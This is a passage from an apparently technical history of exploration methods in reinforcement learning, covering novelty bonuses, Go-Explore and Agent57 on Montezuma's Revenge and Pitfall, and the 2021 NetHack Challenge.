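That is one attempt in 5,832 for *k* = 3, one in 1.9 million for *k* = 5, and one in 3.6 trillion for *k* = 10.

Random play can reach the key because many slightly different sequences of actions lead to it. If only one of the 18¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 decisions worked, random play would practically never find it. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. If an attempt lasts about 100 steps, that is one success in 5,000 attempts, or *k* ≈ 3 in the simplified model. Salimans and Chen write the probability of reaching the key as the product of the probabilities of passing five obstacles: getting down the first ladder, down the rope, down the second ladder, over the skull and up the third ladder. If the five were equally hard, a random player who passed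 each about 18% of the time would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts.

It is puzzling that the deep Q-network scored nothing, because it trained for 50 million steps, and purely random play would have found the key about a hundred times in that many steps.

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a post about the same work, separates two problems. The exploration problem is to find a sequence of actions that earns a reward, and the learning problem is to remember that sequence and adapt it to slightly different situations. The deep Q-network probably had trouble with both. Once ε had fallen to 0.1, nine moves in ten followed the network's estimates, which meant little before the first reward, so the agent explored even less widely than a random player. When it did find the key, it had little chance to learn from it. In the standard settings, the network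 trains on 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so it uses each step only about eight times before newer ones replace it, which is not much when the reward's value has to spread back over 100 decisions.

Later results support this reading. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that newer algorithms reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. They conclude that the early failures were not necessarily failures of exploration. Getting beyond the first few rooms was harder.

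Dying makes both problems worse. A lost life undoes progress, and the deep Q-network's training treated each lost life as the end of the game, with no reward to come. This gives an agent a reason to avoid risky jumps, even if the only way to the key requires one. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) measured the effect using another algorithm, A3C, with an added reward for novelty. It averaged 143 points when training treated a lost life as the end of the game and 1,127 when it did not.

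Some games also give rewards that lead an agent away from good play. In Pitfall, an explorer runs through a jungle of 255 rooms that contain just 32 treasures. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) calls the game's rewards deceptive because many actions, such as running into an enemy, lose a few points. Standing still scores zero, which is better than exploring badly, so most algorithms learn not to move. The deep Q-network was at a further disadvantage because during training it counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so a minor collision subtracted as much as a treasure added.

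### Paying the agent for novelty

The main remedy was to add a second reward that the agent gets for reaching unfamiliar states. In its simplest form, the program counts its visits to each state and pays a bonus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to state *s* and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half as much and the hundredth a tenth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average over *N* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

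In the fifteen-square corridor from the first section, for example, the agent can easily keep a table of counts for all thirty states. The squares in the middle soon lose their bonus, which makes the ends more attractive, and the agent reaches the key. Holding the key turns every square into a new state, so the walk back to the right also earns bonuses. The agent therefore has a reason to go to the door before it has ever scored a point.

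Plain counting fails in a video game because the same screen almost never appears twice. The explorer may be one pixel further left, or the skull may have moved. Nearly every screen would have a count of zero and earn the same bonus.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate that carries over between similar screens. They trained a density model, a program that gives the probability of a screen in light of all the screens it has seen so far. Theirs worked on a small grey version of each screen and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. Two of its probabilities matter:

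- ρ is the probability that the model gives to the current screen *before* training on it.
- ρ′ is the probability that it gives to the same screen immediately *after* training on it once.

If the model were simply counting, and had seen the screen *N* times among *n* screens, then ρ would equal *N*/*n* and ρ′ would equal (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Solving these two equations for *N* gives the pseudo-count:

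$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Suppose ρ = 0.010 and ρ′ = 0.019. Then *N* = 0.010 × 0.981 / 0.009, or about 1.1, so the model behaves as if this screen had appeared roughly once before. If another screen has the same ρ but a ρ′ of only 0.0101, its pseudo-count is about 99, because one more sighting hardly changed the model. The first screen's bonus is more than nine times the second's, although the model gave both screens the same probability beforehand.

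Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to a version of the deep Q-network. After 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play, their agent had reached 15 rooms, compared with two for the same agent without the bonus. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points by then and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600. This was the first real progress on the game by a method without human demonstrations, though the average was still below the tester's 4,367.

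In Pitfall, A3C averaged −9 points without the bonus and −156 with it, presumably because an agent that moves around more also collides more often.

### Random network distillation

Two years later, Burda and colleagues found a simpler way to measure novelty, which was also easier to use with many copies of the game running at once. Their method, random network distillation (RND), needs no density model. It works as follows:

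1. The program creates a *target* network with random weights and never changes it. For any screen, the target outputs a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same ones.
2. It creates a second network, the *predictor*, whose task is to reproduce the target's output.
3. When the agent reaches a screen *x*, both networks process it, and the bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖², where *f* is the target and *f̂* the predictor.
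4. The program divides the bonus by a running measure of its usual size, so that it stays on a similar scale throughout training.
5. It trains the predictor on the screens that the agent has visited, which makes the error on them smaller next time.

The error measures novelty because a neural network usually does better on inputs similar to those in its training. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, which would end all bonuses, but in this test it did not.

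Earlier methods had also used prediction error as a bonus, but most of them predicted the next screen from the current screen and the action. Researchers illustrate the weakness of these methods with a thought experiment in which a room contains a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so the error stays high and the agent can collect bonuses forever by standing in front of the television. RND avoids this because the target's output depends only on the current screen, so the predictor has all the information it needs to match it. Static might still earn a bonus for a while, since each picture of it is new.

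Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, they used "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore cannot predict whether its next step will take it across. When they changed the bonus to reward errors in predicting the next screen, the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 with RND.

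Part of RND's success came from other changes. Burda and colleagues kept separate value estimates for points and for novelty, and let the novelty estimate continue past the end of a game. Dying then reduces the agent's expected reward much less, because the estimate still includes new places it could reach in the next game. They also raised γ for the game's own points from 0.99 to 0.999, which greatly improved the score. This change increases the weight of a reward 500 decisions away from less than 1% of its value to about 61%.

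Another experiment removed the game's points and trained agents on novelty alone. These agents still found more than half of the first level's rooms, and one run found 21. The exploration therefore came from the novelty bonus rather than the score.

It is less clear that RND's bonus is better than the older pseudo-count. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compares several bonuses on the same, stronger version of the deep Q-network. The pseudo-count reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, doing as well as the newer bonuses. The test left out RND's other techniques, so it is not a fair trial of the full method, but it suggests that much of the gain from 3,439 to 8,152 points came from better learning algorithms and more play.

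RND's best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level once, with a score of 17,500. The agent usually failed to finish because it didn't save its keys. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player must keep two keys and leave easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus was too small to make up for those lost points. The bonus encouraged the agent to explore what was nearby, but the agent could not plan across many rooms.

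RND's results on other games were mixed. It beat the average human on Venture and Gravitar, but an agent without the bonus also did so on Gravitar. It scored well below the human average on Private Eye (8,666 against 69,571) and Pitfall (−3 against 6,464).

### Learning from a demonstration

Other researchers avoided most of the exploration by using data from human play. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) started training games from positions a human player had reached. The agent in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) learned from recorded human games and beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games.

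Aytar and colleagues trained an agent using ordinary YouTube videos, which don't record which buttons the player pressed. They first trained a network to match up the same moment of the game in different videos, despite differences in colour, size and timing. Then they placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of one video and gave the agent half a point for each checkpoint it reached in roughly the right order. This gave the agent rewards every few steps in a game that otherwise has almost none. The agent beat the human baseline on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and even Pitfall.

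Salimans and Chen of OpenAI needed only one demonstration. They recorded about 15 minutes of play worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Training then worked backwards through the recording, with the agent at first starting every game near the end. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score for the remaining part, the program moved the starting point slightly earlier. In the first room, for example, the agent began right in front of the key, where one jump was enough, then halfway up the ladder, then on the far side of the skull. By the end of training, it played from the start of the game without the recording.

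The fifteen-square corridor shows why this saves so much time. From the start, a coin-flipping player almost never makes all 21 moves of the shortest win. If it starts one move from the door with the key in hand, half of its attempts succeed. Once it has learned that move, it can start two moves away, with only one new choice to get right. Each of the 21 stages needs only a couple of lucky attempts. Salimans and Chen confirmed the pattern in a similar toy problem, where learning time grew exponentially with path length under the usual method but only with the square of that length under theirs.

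The resulting agent scored 74,500, more than its teachers did. The table compares this score with the other results. The table's playing times assume 60 frames per second. Most of Burda and colleagues' agents played for about the time shown.

| Player | Score | Rooms found in level 1 | Playing time in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | – | none |
| Deep Q-network (Mnih and colleagues) | 0 | – | 38 days |
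| Deep Q-network with pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues) | 3,439 | 15 | 19 days |
| Policy network without a bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 | – | about 1 year |
| Policy network with RND (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 | 22 for the best version | about 1 year |
| One demonstration (Salimans and Chen) | 74,500 | – | about 26 years |
| Professional tester (Mnih and colleagues) | 4,367 | – | about 2 hours |
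| Average human (Burda and colleagues) | 4,753 | – | – |
| Average human expert (Lehman and colleagues) | 34,900 | – | – |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because Salimans and Chen's agent played a version of the game without sticky actions, in which the same moves always have the same result. When they added sticky actions, its average fell to 10,000. That was still above the RND agent's average and the human baseline, so the agent had learned more than a fixed list of moves. But small disturbances cut most of its score, which suggests that it depended heavily on staying close to the route it had learned.

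Salimans and Chen used the same standard learning algorithm as Burda and colleagues. With the exploration largely done for it, the algorithm learned to play well for twelve minutes at a time. OpenAI concluded that exploration is harder than learning in this game. That seems right given this experiment, although the learning was not easy either. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the settings needed careful tuning, and some runs failed entirely.

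People had found the route the agent learned from, so the result is not evidence that a program could explore the game by itself. The method also relied on restoring the game to any saved moment, which a human player cannot do. The agent did make some small discoveries close to the recorded route. It collected diamonds that the demonstrators had missed, and used a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. The same method did not work well on Pitfall or Gravitar, even with a demonstration to follow. Later in 2018, Go-Explore combined this backward training with a program that found the routes itself.

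## The hardest Atari games are beaten, 2018 to 2021

In autumn 2018, agents with novelty bonuses could find most of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but rarely finished it, and they had not scored above zero on Pitfall. Two programs then passed the usual human baseline on both games. Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, records the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. Agent57, from DeepMind, adjusts how much it explores to suit the game. The first version of Go-Explore relied on shortcuts that competing agents did not use, and researchers disagreed about whether it had solved the same problem.

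### Detachment and derailment

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest two reasons why novelty bonuses stall. The first, which they call detachment, arises because an agent uses up a novelty bonus by collecting it.

Suppose an agent starts every game between two mazes, each a single passage of ten squares. The bonus for a square is β/√*N* after *N* visits. The agent happens to go west first, and after a hundred games it has reached the fifth square. Those five squares now have about a tenth of their original bonus, while the sixth still has all of it. Then a few random steps take the agent east, where every square is new, and it spends the next thousand games there. Its network now trains mostly on eastern squares, and neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new ones. Once the eastern bonuses have shrunk too, the sixth western square still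 has its full bonus. But to reach it, the agent must cross five squares with almost no bonus, and it may no longer be able to cross them.

Derailment happens on the way back to a promising place, because most agents explore by adding random actions to their learned behavior throughout the game. If a route needs 100 exact moves and each move has a one in ten chance of going wrong, the agent completes it with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts. If the chance is one in a hundred, the agent succeeds 37% of the time but hardly explores when it arrives. Real games forgive many wrong moves, so these figures exaggerate the problem. In Amer's podcast *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games*, Huizinga gives a more realistic example, in which an agent that makes random moves in level one mostly dies before it can explore level two.

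### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. To decide which screens count as the same place, it turns each screen grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and keeps only eight shades. Screens that look identical after this form one *cell*. If a skull moves slightly, the cell usually stays the same, but moving the explorer to another platform produces a new one.

The program also keeps an archive of cells, which at first contains only the start of the game. It then repeats these steps:

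1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, favouring cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. It returns to that cell by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. It makes 100 random decisions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action, so that the explorer tends to keep moving in one direction.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the route there, the score and a saved copy of the game.
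5. If it has found a better route to an old cell, meaning one with a higher score or the same score in fewer moves, it replaces the old route.

This phase uses no neural network and no learning in the usual sense. It still works well because it can return to cells it has already reached, and the fifteen-square corridor has only thirty of them. Even if the program chose among them with equal probability and took one random step each time, it would pick the right cell at least once in thirty tries on average and step the right way half the time. Each of the 21 moves would then take at most about 60 tries on average, for a total of roughly 1,300 steps, whereas a coin-flipping player who always starts from the beginning needs about two million games.

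The result is a list of moves that works only if the game reacts exactly the same way each time. In a second phase, a neural network therefore learns to follow the route despite random disturbances. Ecoffet and colleagues trained it using Salimans and Chen's backward training, with sticky actions turned on. Training on one route succeeded in only 40% of attempts, while training on ten routes at once succeeded in all five attempts.

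### The scores

On Montezuma's Revenge, 57 of 100 exploration runs completed the first level, after an average of about 11 hours on a single 22-core machine. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug in which a certain sequence of moves keeps the explorer in the final treasure room indefinitely, where 1,000-point gems keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second phase. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts, and completed the first level 99.8% of the time.

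A second version used *domain knowledge*, meaning facts about the game that people supply. Each cell now combined the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held, which hand-written code read from the screen. The final network still received only the pixels as input. It averaged 666,474 points and 49.7 levels. Its training routes ended with level three, but later levels are almost identical to the third. With the time limit removed, the best run lasted 28.7 hours of game time and scored 18,003,200, compared with a human world record of 1,219,200.

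On Pitfall, the version without domain knowledge found 22 rooms and no treasure. Many of Pitfall's rooms look the same, so the program put different rooms into the same cell and didn't record that it had reached a new room. When the cells included the room number, the program found all 255 rooms, and the trained networks averaged 59,494 points.

Domain knowledge raised the program's score on Montezuma's Revenge about fifteenfold, and without it the program scored no points on Pitfall. Supplying this knowledge takes far less work than recording a whole game, but someone has to know that rooms and keys matter.

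### Whether it was the same game

Lehman and colleagues announced the first Go-Explore results in November 2018, and critics objected within days. The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018) quotes Julian Togelius, a researcher on AI and games, who said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard" and simply searches, which it can do because the game is deterministic and the program can reset it.

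Part of the criticism was that the only randomness in the original tests was a short wait of random length at the start of each game. When the Uber team added sticky actions, the average score fell from 35,410 to 19,540 without domain knowledge and from 469,209 to 72,543 with it, which showed that the networks had relied heavily on the game's predictability. The team then retrained them with sticky actions, and by 12 December the averages were 33,836 and 281,264. This resolved the criticism of the testing, and the later figures of 43,763 and 666,474 also include sticky actions.

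Whether agents should also face sticky actions in training was harder to settle. The RND agent, which held the previous record among agents tested with sticky actions throughout, trained with them in every game and could never load a saved position. Go-Explore explored without any random disturbance and returned to earlier positions by loading saved games, so it could not be thrown off course on the way back. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) concludes that a benchmark should have the same randomness in training as in testing, because this is closer to realistic tasks.

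Lehman and colleagues replied that many real problems come with a simulator. Engineers usually train robots in simulation first, for example, because practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it. In such cases the final policy's reliability is what matters, and there is little reason to make finding it harder than necessary. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem and accepted that RND still held the record on the harder kind. Saved games alone had not made the problem easy, however. Ecoffet and colleagues add that UCT, a standard search method, scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge even with full access to the simulator.

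They also describe a case where their method would fail. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy road, and there is a bridge some distance away. In a simulation without randomness, Go-Explore will eventually find a sequence of steps that gets through the traffic. The program keeps this route because it is shorter than going over the bridge, but no policy can follow it safely once the traffic varies.

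The reply is convincing for problems with a good simulator, but it doesn't justify comparing Go-Explore's scores directly with RND's, because finding the way back to a distant room is a large part of what makes the game hard.

### Returning without saved games

The stronger answer was a new version of the program. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) describes a network trained to walk back to a chosen cell, given a target along with the screen. Distant targets are too hard to learn to reach directly, so the network aims for one cell after another along the best known route. It also gets extra training on its own rare successes at difficult obstacles.

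Once the agent arrives, it explores with equal probability either by acting at random, as before, or by giving the network new targets nearby or elsewhere in the archive. Following targets found more than four times as many new cells as acting at random, probably because a network that has learned to climb one ladder can climb others.

This agent averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, far above RND and the human baseline. That result answers the objection about saved games, but Ecoffet and colleagues tested the agent only with the hand-written cells, so it does not show how well the method works with neither saved games nor domain knowledge. Saved games still helped a great deal. An improved version of the original method, which used them, averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

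The same work has the best evidence for the original diagnosis. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. Go-Explore reliably found solutions. An agent with a novelty bonus based on the same hand-written cells found none in a billion frames, 50 times as much practice as Go-Explore had. It got bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. This fits derailment well, but only Go-Explore could restore saved states in this test, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the idea and how much from that shortcut.

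### Agent57

In March 2020, DeepMind took on the broader problem of beating the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, which no single program had done. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game, had the highest average score but beat the baseline on only 51 games and scored zero on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. An average can hide such failures, because a score hundreds of times the human baseline on one game makes up for zeros on many others.

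The games need different strategies. Montezuma's Revenge calls mainly for exploration. In Skiing, the agent gets its whole reward at the end of the run, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so it has to connect the result with a turn it made long before. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore trained 32 policies at once. Policy *j* tries to collect

$$r_t = r^{\text{game}}_t + \beta_j\, r^{\text{novelty}}_t,$$

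with its own weight β*ⱼ* for novelty and its own discount factor γ*ⱼ* for future rewards. The weights run from 0 to 0.3 and the discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, at which a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 90% of its value. The policies that care most about novelty have the shortest horizons, since novelty bonuses arrive often.

The novelty reward has two parts. The first compares the screen with others from the same game and resets when a new game begins. The second, RND, can multiply the first by up to five if the screen is also new across all of training. Because the first part resets, the agent can always earn some novelty reward on a familiar route, which should make detachment less likely.

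Before each game, Agent57's controller picks one of the 32 policies. It mostly picks those that scored the most points in recent games, but it sometimes tries the others. It ignores older games because the policies keep changing. An earlier DeepMind agent, R2D2, could beat the human baseline in Skiing with a long horizon (a discount factor of 0.9999), but the same setting made it unstable across the full set of games. Agent57's controller solved this problem because it can choose the long horizon only where it helps.

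The agent also has separate networks for estimating points and novelty. Badia and colleagues show the benefit with a simple game in which an agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room. Touching the coin earns a point and ends the game. A policy that seeks points should go straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty should avoid it and visit every other square. When the novelty reward was large, a single network struggled to learn both policies, and two networks did much better.

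Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games, using the same settings for each. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of continuous play. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye took longer, and Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

Agent57's result on Skiing is less certain than the others. It scored −4,203 against a human baseline of −4,337, a margin of 134 points, while its reported spread was about 600 points. Badia and colleagues also counted the highest average reached during training, which tends to overstate the performance of a program whose scores fluctuate. They did not use sticky actions, and Ecoffet and colleagues object that this made the games easier and mostly deterministic.

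The table sets out these differences in conditions. "Position cells" are the hand-written ones, and "screen cells" are the shrunken pictures.

| Program | Loads saved games | Randomness in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | no | sticky actions throughout | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, screen cells (2019) | yes | second phase only | 43,763 | no treasure found |
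| Go-Explore, position cells (2019) | yes | second phase only | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| Go-Explore, improved screen cells (2020) | yes | second phase only | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, position cells (2020) | yes | second phase only | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, learned return, position cells (2020) | no | throughout | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Agent57 (2020) | no | random wait at the start | 9,352 | 18,756 |
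| Human baseline | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Agent57 scored only slightly higher than RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and it did so under easier conditions. Its achievement was to do reasonably well on every game in the benchmark with one design.

### What "human level" meant

Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

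The human baseline comes from DeepMind's professional tester, who had about two hours of practice per game. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's level. They found world records for 58 Atari games and converted them to a scale on which the tester's score is 100%. The median record was about 4,400%.

Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale, where 100% is the human baseline. When Toromanoff and colleagues set 100% at the world record instead, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. They label any score below 1% of the record as failing. Agent57 would get that label on Montezuma's Revenge, where it reached 197% of the human baseline but only about 0.8% of the record.

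The records, by contrast, are a very demanding standard. They are the best results any registered player ever achieved, often over many hours, while Agent57's games ended after 30 minutes. Scores in some games grow almost in proportion to playing time, so the time limit explains part of the gap. Agent57 can fairly be described as playing every game at least about as well as a competent person after an afternoon's practice. The 2016 survey set its all-Atari milestone at the level of professional testers, so that lower standard is the relevant one for its forecast.

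### Montezuma's Revenge today

After programs passed the baseline, much of the research turned to how much practice they needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57. A 200-fold saving on Agent57's 78 billion frames is about 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. On Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion.

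Montezuma's Revenge remains difficult for agents with less practice than this. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most novelty methods still fail to score at all. In its tests, RND needed 50 million steps to make progress, while a new method that rewards the agent for improving its predictions, rather than for prediction errors, needed 20 million. A reimplementation of Never Give Up, the agent that Agent57 was built on, had scored nothing after 50 million steps.

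*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer. It plays one copy of the game for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, with sticky actions and no saved games. Wayfarer learns *options*, which are skills that last for many moves, and chooses among them as if each were a single action.

To find useful options without any points, Wayfarer looks for features of the screen that change slowly as it plays. In a house with two rooms and a narrow door, an agent that moves at random stays in one room for a long time before it happens to cross. The slowest feature will therefore have one value in the first room and another in the second. If *u* is such a feature, *x* the screen now and *x*′ the screen a few steps later, one option gets the reward

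$$u(x') - u(x)$$

and a second gets the same amount with the opposite sign. One learns to go through the door in one direction, and the other learns to come back. To stop an option from collecting reward for a clock that ticks by itself, the agent favours features that help it work out which action it took.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer can reach the key with a handful of options instead of about 70 single decisions. Options that Wayfarer learned when it had seen only that room also worked in rooms it had never visited, where they let the explorer go down ladders, use ropes and avoid skulls. The game had been difficult because agents had to learn each new room from nothing, and this transfer removes that need.

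Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten games that Badia and colleagues had singled out as hardest. It scored higher than the other agents on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but no higher than the human baseline on either. Its median score over the ten games was 69% of that baseline. No agent scored above zero on Pitfall, although one of Wayfarer's options had learned to cross a deadly pool there. Programs can beat Montezuma's Revenge with saved games, domain knowledge or years of practice, but the best agents in this comparison could not match a human tester with two hours of practice, even after 39 days of play.

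Researchers still use search methods, which keep finding bugs in the game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one in which an explorer carrying a key jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform, loses the key and gains points. Because the first room's key reappears, the program could repeat this forever and stop exploring. A high score in Montezuma's Revenge therefore does not always mean that a program has got further. The researchers had to write code to detect the jump and discard those games.

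Language models have mostly been used to support other methods in this work. *Intelligent Go-Explore* uses one to replace Go-Explore's hand-written rules for choosing where to explore. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model helps plan a learning agent's steps in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent gets five facts that people defined in advance, four about where the explorer is and one about the key. The test covers only the first room, where the agent can earn at most 400 points.

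## The 2021 NetHack Challenge

Go-Explore can reuse the routes it finds in Montezuma's Revenge because the rooms never change. This doesn't work in NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, hand-written bots easily beat neural agents, but neither group came close to finishing the game.

### The game

NetHack, released in 1987, is a descendant of an older dungeon game called Rogue. The screen shows one level of the dungeon as a grid of text characters, 79 wide and 21 high. An @ sign is the hero, the letter d is a dog, jackal or wolf, and other symbols stand for doors, stairs and objects. The player types commands one key at a time, and the monsters wait for each move.

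The hero has to go down through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor at the bottom, carry it out through five very difficult final levels and offer it to a god. Players call this an ascension, because the hero becomes a demigod. The game uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm creates new levels for each game, so players cannot memorise them. Death is permanent, so a player whose hero dies starts again with a new hero in a new dungeon. There are 13 roles, from the sturdy Valkyrie to the feeble Tourist, and each calls for a different style of play.

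NetHack has more than 450 kinds of object and 580 kinds of monster, and much of the difficulty lies in how they affect each other. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Medusa's island, where the hero has to cross water. Water rusts metal armour and washes the text off scrolls, and a kraken may seize the hero and drown them. A can of grease makes a bag waterproof and stops the kraken from getting a grip. But if the can is cursed, the grease ends up on the hero's hands, and they drop their weapon. A towel wipes the grease off and also works as a blindfold against Medusa, whose gaze kills at once. A mirror reflects her gaze back at her.

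Experts usually need tens of thousands of turns to win NetHack, and an average winning game can take hundreds of thousands. Many people play for years before their first win, often with the help of a wiki. Still, luck does not decide most games for a really good player. By October 2020, the longest winning streak on a popular public server was 61 games, though the player may have picked the same kind of hero each time.

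### The NetHack Learning Environment

Küttler and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, built software that lets a program play the full game of NetHack. It runs version 3.6.6, the latest at the time, with the rules unchanged. The program receives the map, the hero's health and other statistics, the inventory and the latest message, and returns an action.

The researchers who chose NetHack wanted a game that was both complex and fast to run, a combination they considered rare. On a laptop, with random play, NetHack ran at 14,400 steps per second, compared with 900 for Montezuma's Revenge and 60 for a test based on Minecraft. At NetHack's speed, a billion steps take about 19 hours.

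Procedural generation also makes it hard to do well by memorising dungeons. When Küttler and colleagues trained agents on a small fixed set of dungeons, the agents did well in those and poorly in new ones. The gap was small once the set contained at least 1,000 dungeons. Unlike the original Angry Birds, NetHack can always generate new levels to practise on.

The methods that had worked on Montezuma's Revenge were poorly suited to NetHack. Go-Explore recognised familiar places by shrinking the screen, which probably wouldn't work in NetHack because each level combines hundreds of symbols in a way that almost never recurs. Random network distillation (RND), a method from 2018, doesn't require the agent to return to earlier places, but it rewards novelty, and nearly everything in NetHack is new. Agents trained on novelty alone made no significant progress, even in one fixed dungeon.

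The first neural agents trained for a billion steps to raise their in-game score. They averaged 748 points as a Monk, 573 as a Valkyrie, 314 as a Wizard and 11 as a Tourist. Adding random network distillation (RND), a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, to the game reward raised the Tourist's average to 219 but the Monk's only to 780.

Küttler and colleagues proposed calling NetHack solved once an agent could ascend ten times in a row, with random heroes in dungeons it had never seen. They believed this was out of reach for machine learning "in the foreseeable future" and thought it very unlikely that a hand-written bot would ever do it. Neither expectation has a date, so both are much harder to score than the Angry Birds forecast. A single win, such as the one by a language-model agent in 2026, does not meet the standard of ten consecutive ascensions.

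### Earlier bots

People had been writing programs to play such games for decades. *ROG-O-MATIC* (Mauldin, Jacobson and colleagues, 1983) described an expert system that explored the dungeons of Rogue. Several NetHack bots followed, and one of them, BotHack, had won the game long before the 2021 competition.

The program improved quickly, according to the log krajj7 kept on the project's page, *BotHack*. In March 2014, it could do little more than connect to a game. By October, it could finish NetHack in debug mode, where it started with extremely powerful equipment. In December, without that help, it got deep into the dungeon before a demon killed it. On 25 January 2015, its programmer reported that it had won an ordinary game. Slightly modified versions won twice more that June, as a Samurai and as a Knight.

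The final step was a tactic called pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that divides when hit with an iron weapon, so a hero can stand still and create an almost endless supply. Killing them brings experience and produces useful objects. Küttler and colleagues explain that this made BotHack strong enough for the fights late in the game. NetHack's developers later changed the rules to stop pudding farming. They also blocked the method of a 2019 bot, SWAGGINZZZ, which predicted the game's random numbers from the hero's starting items.

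The organisers of the 2021 competition wrote that, to their knowledge, no bot had ever ascended (won the game), but they meant only version 3.6.6. A bot had won an older version in 2015, mainly by using an exploit that no longer existed by the time of the competition.

### The competition

The NetHack Challenge was part of NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists a "showdown" between neural and symbolic methods as one of the challenge's aims. Teams could build and train their programs however they liked.

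Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions. Four tracks shared $20,000 in prizes: best overall agent, best agent with a neural network, best agent without one, and best agent from an academic or independent team. From June to mid-October, each submission played 512 games for a provisional ranking. The top 15 in each track could then enter the final round, where a team could make three submissions, each playing 4,096 games.

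The hero's role, race and other traits varied at random, so a team could not prepare only for Valkyries. AIcrowd, the company that ran the games, limited each one to a million steps or 30 minutes, according to its rules page, *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. A game also ended if the agent had not scored more than 1,000 points after 50,000 steps. The ranking went by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score.

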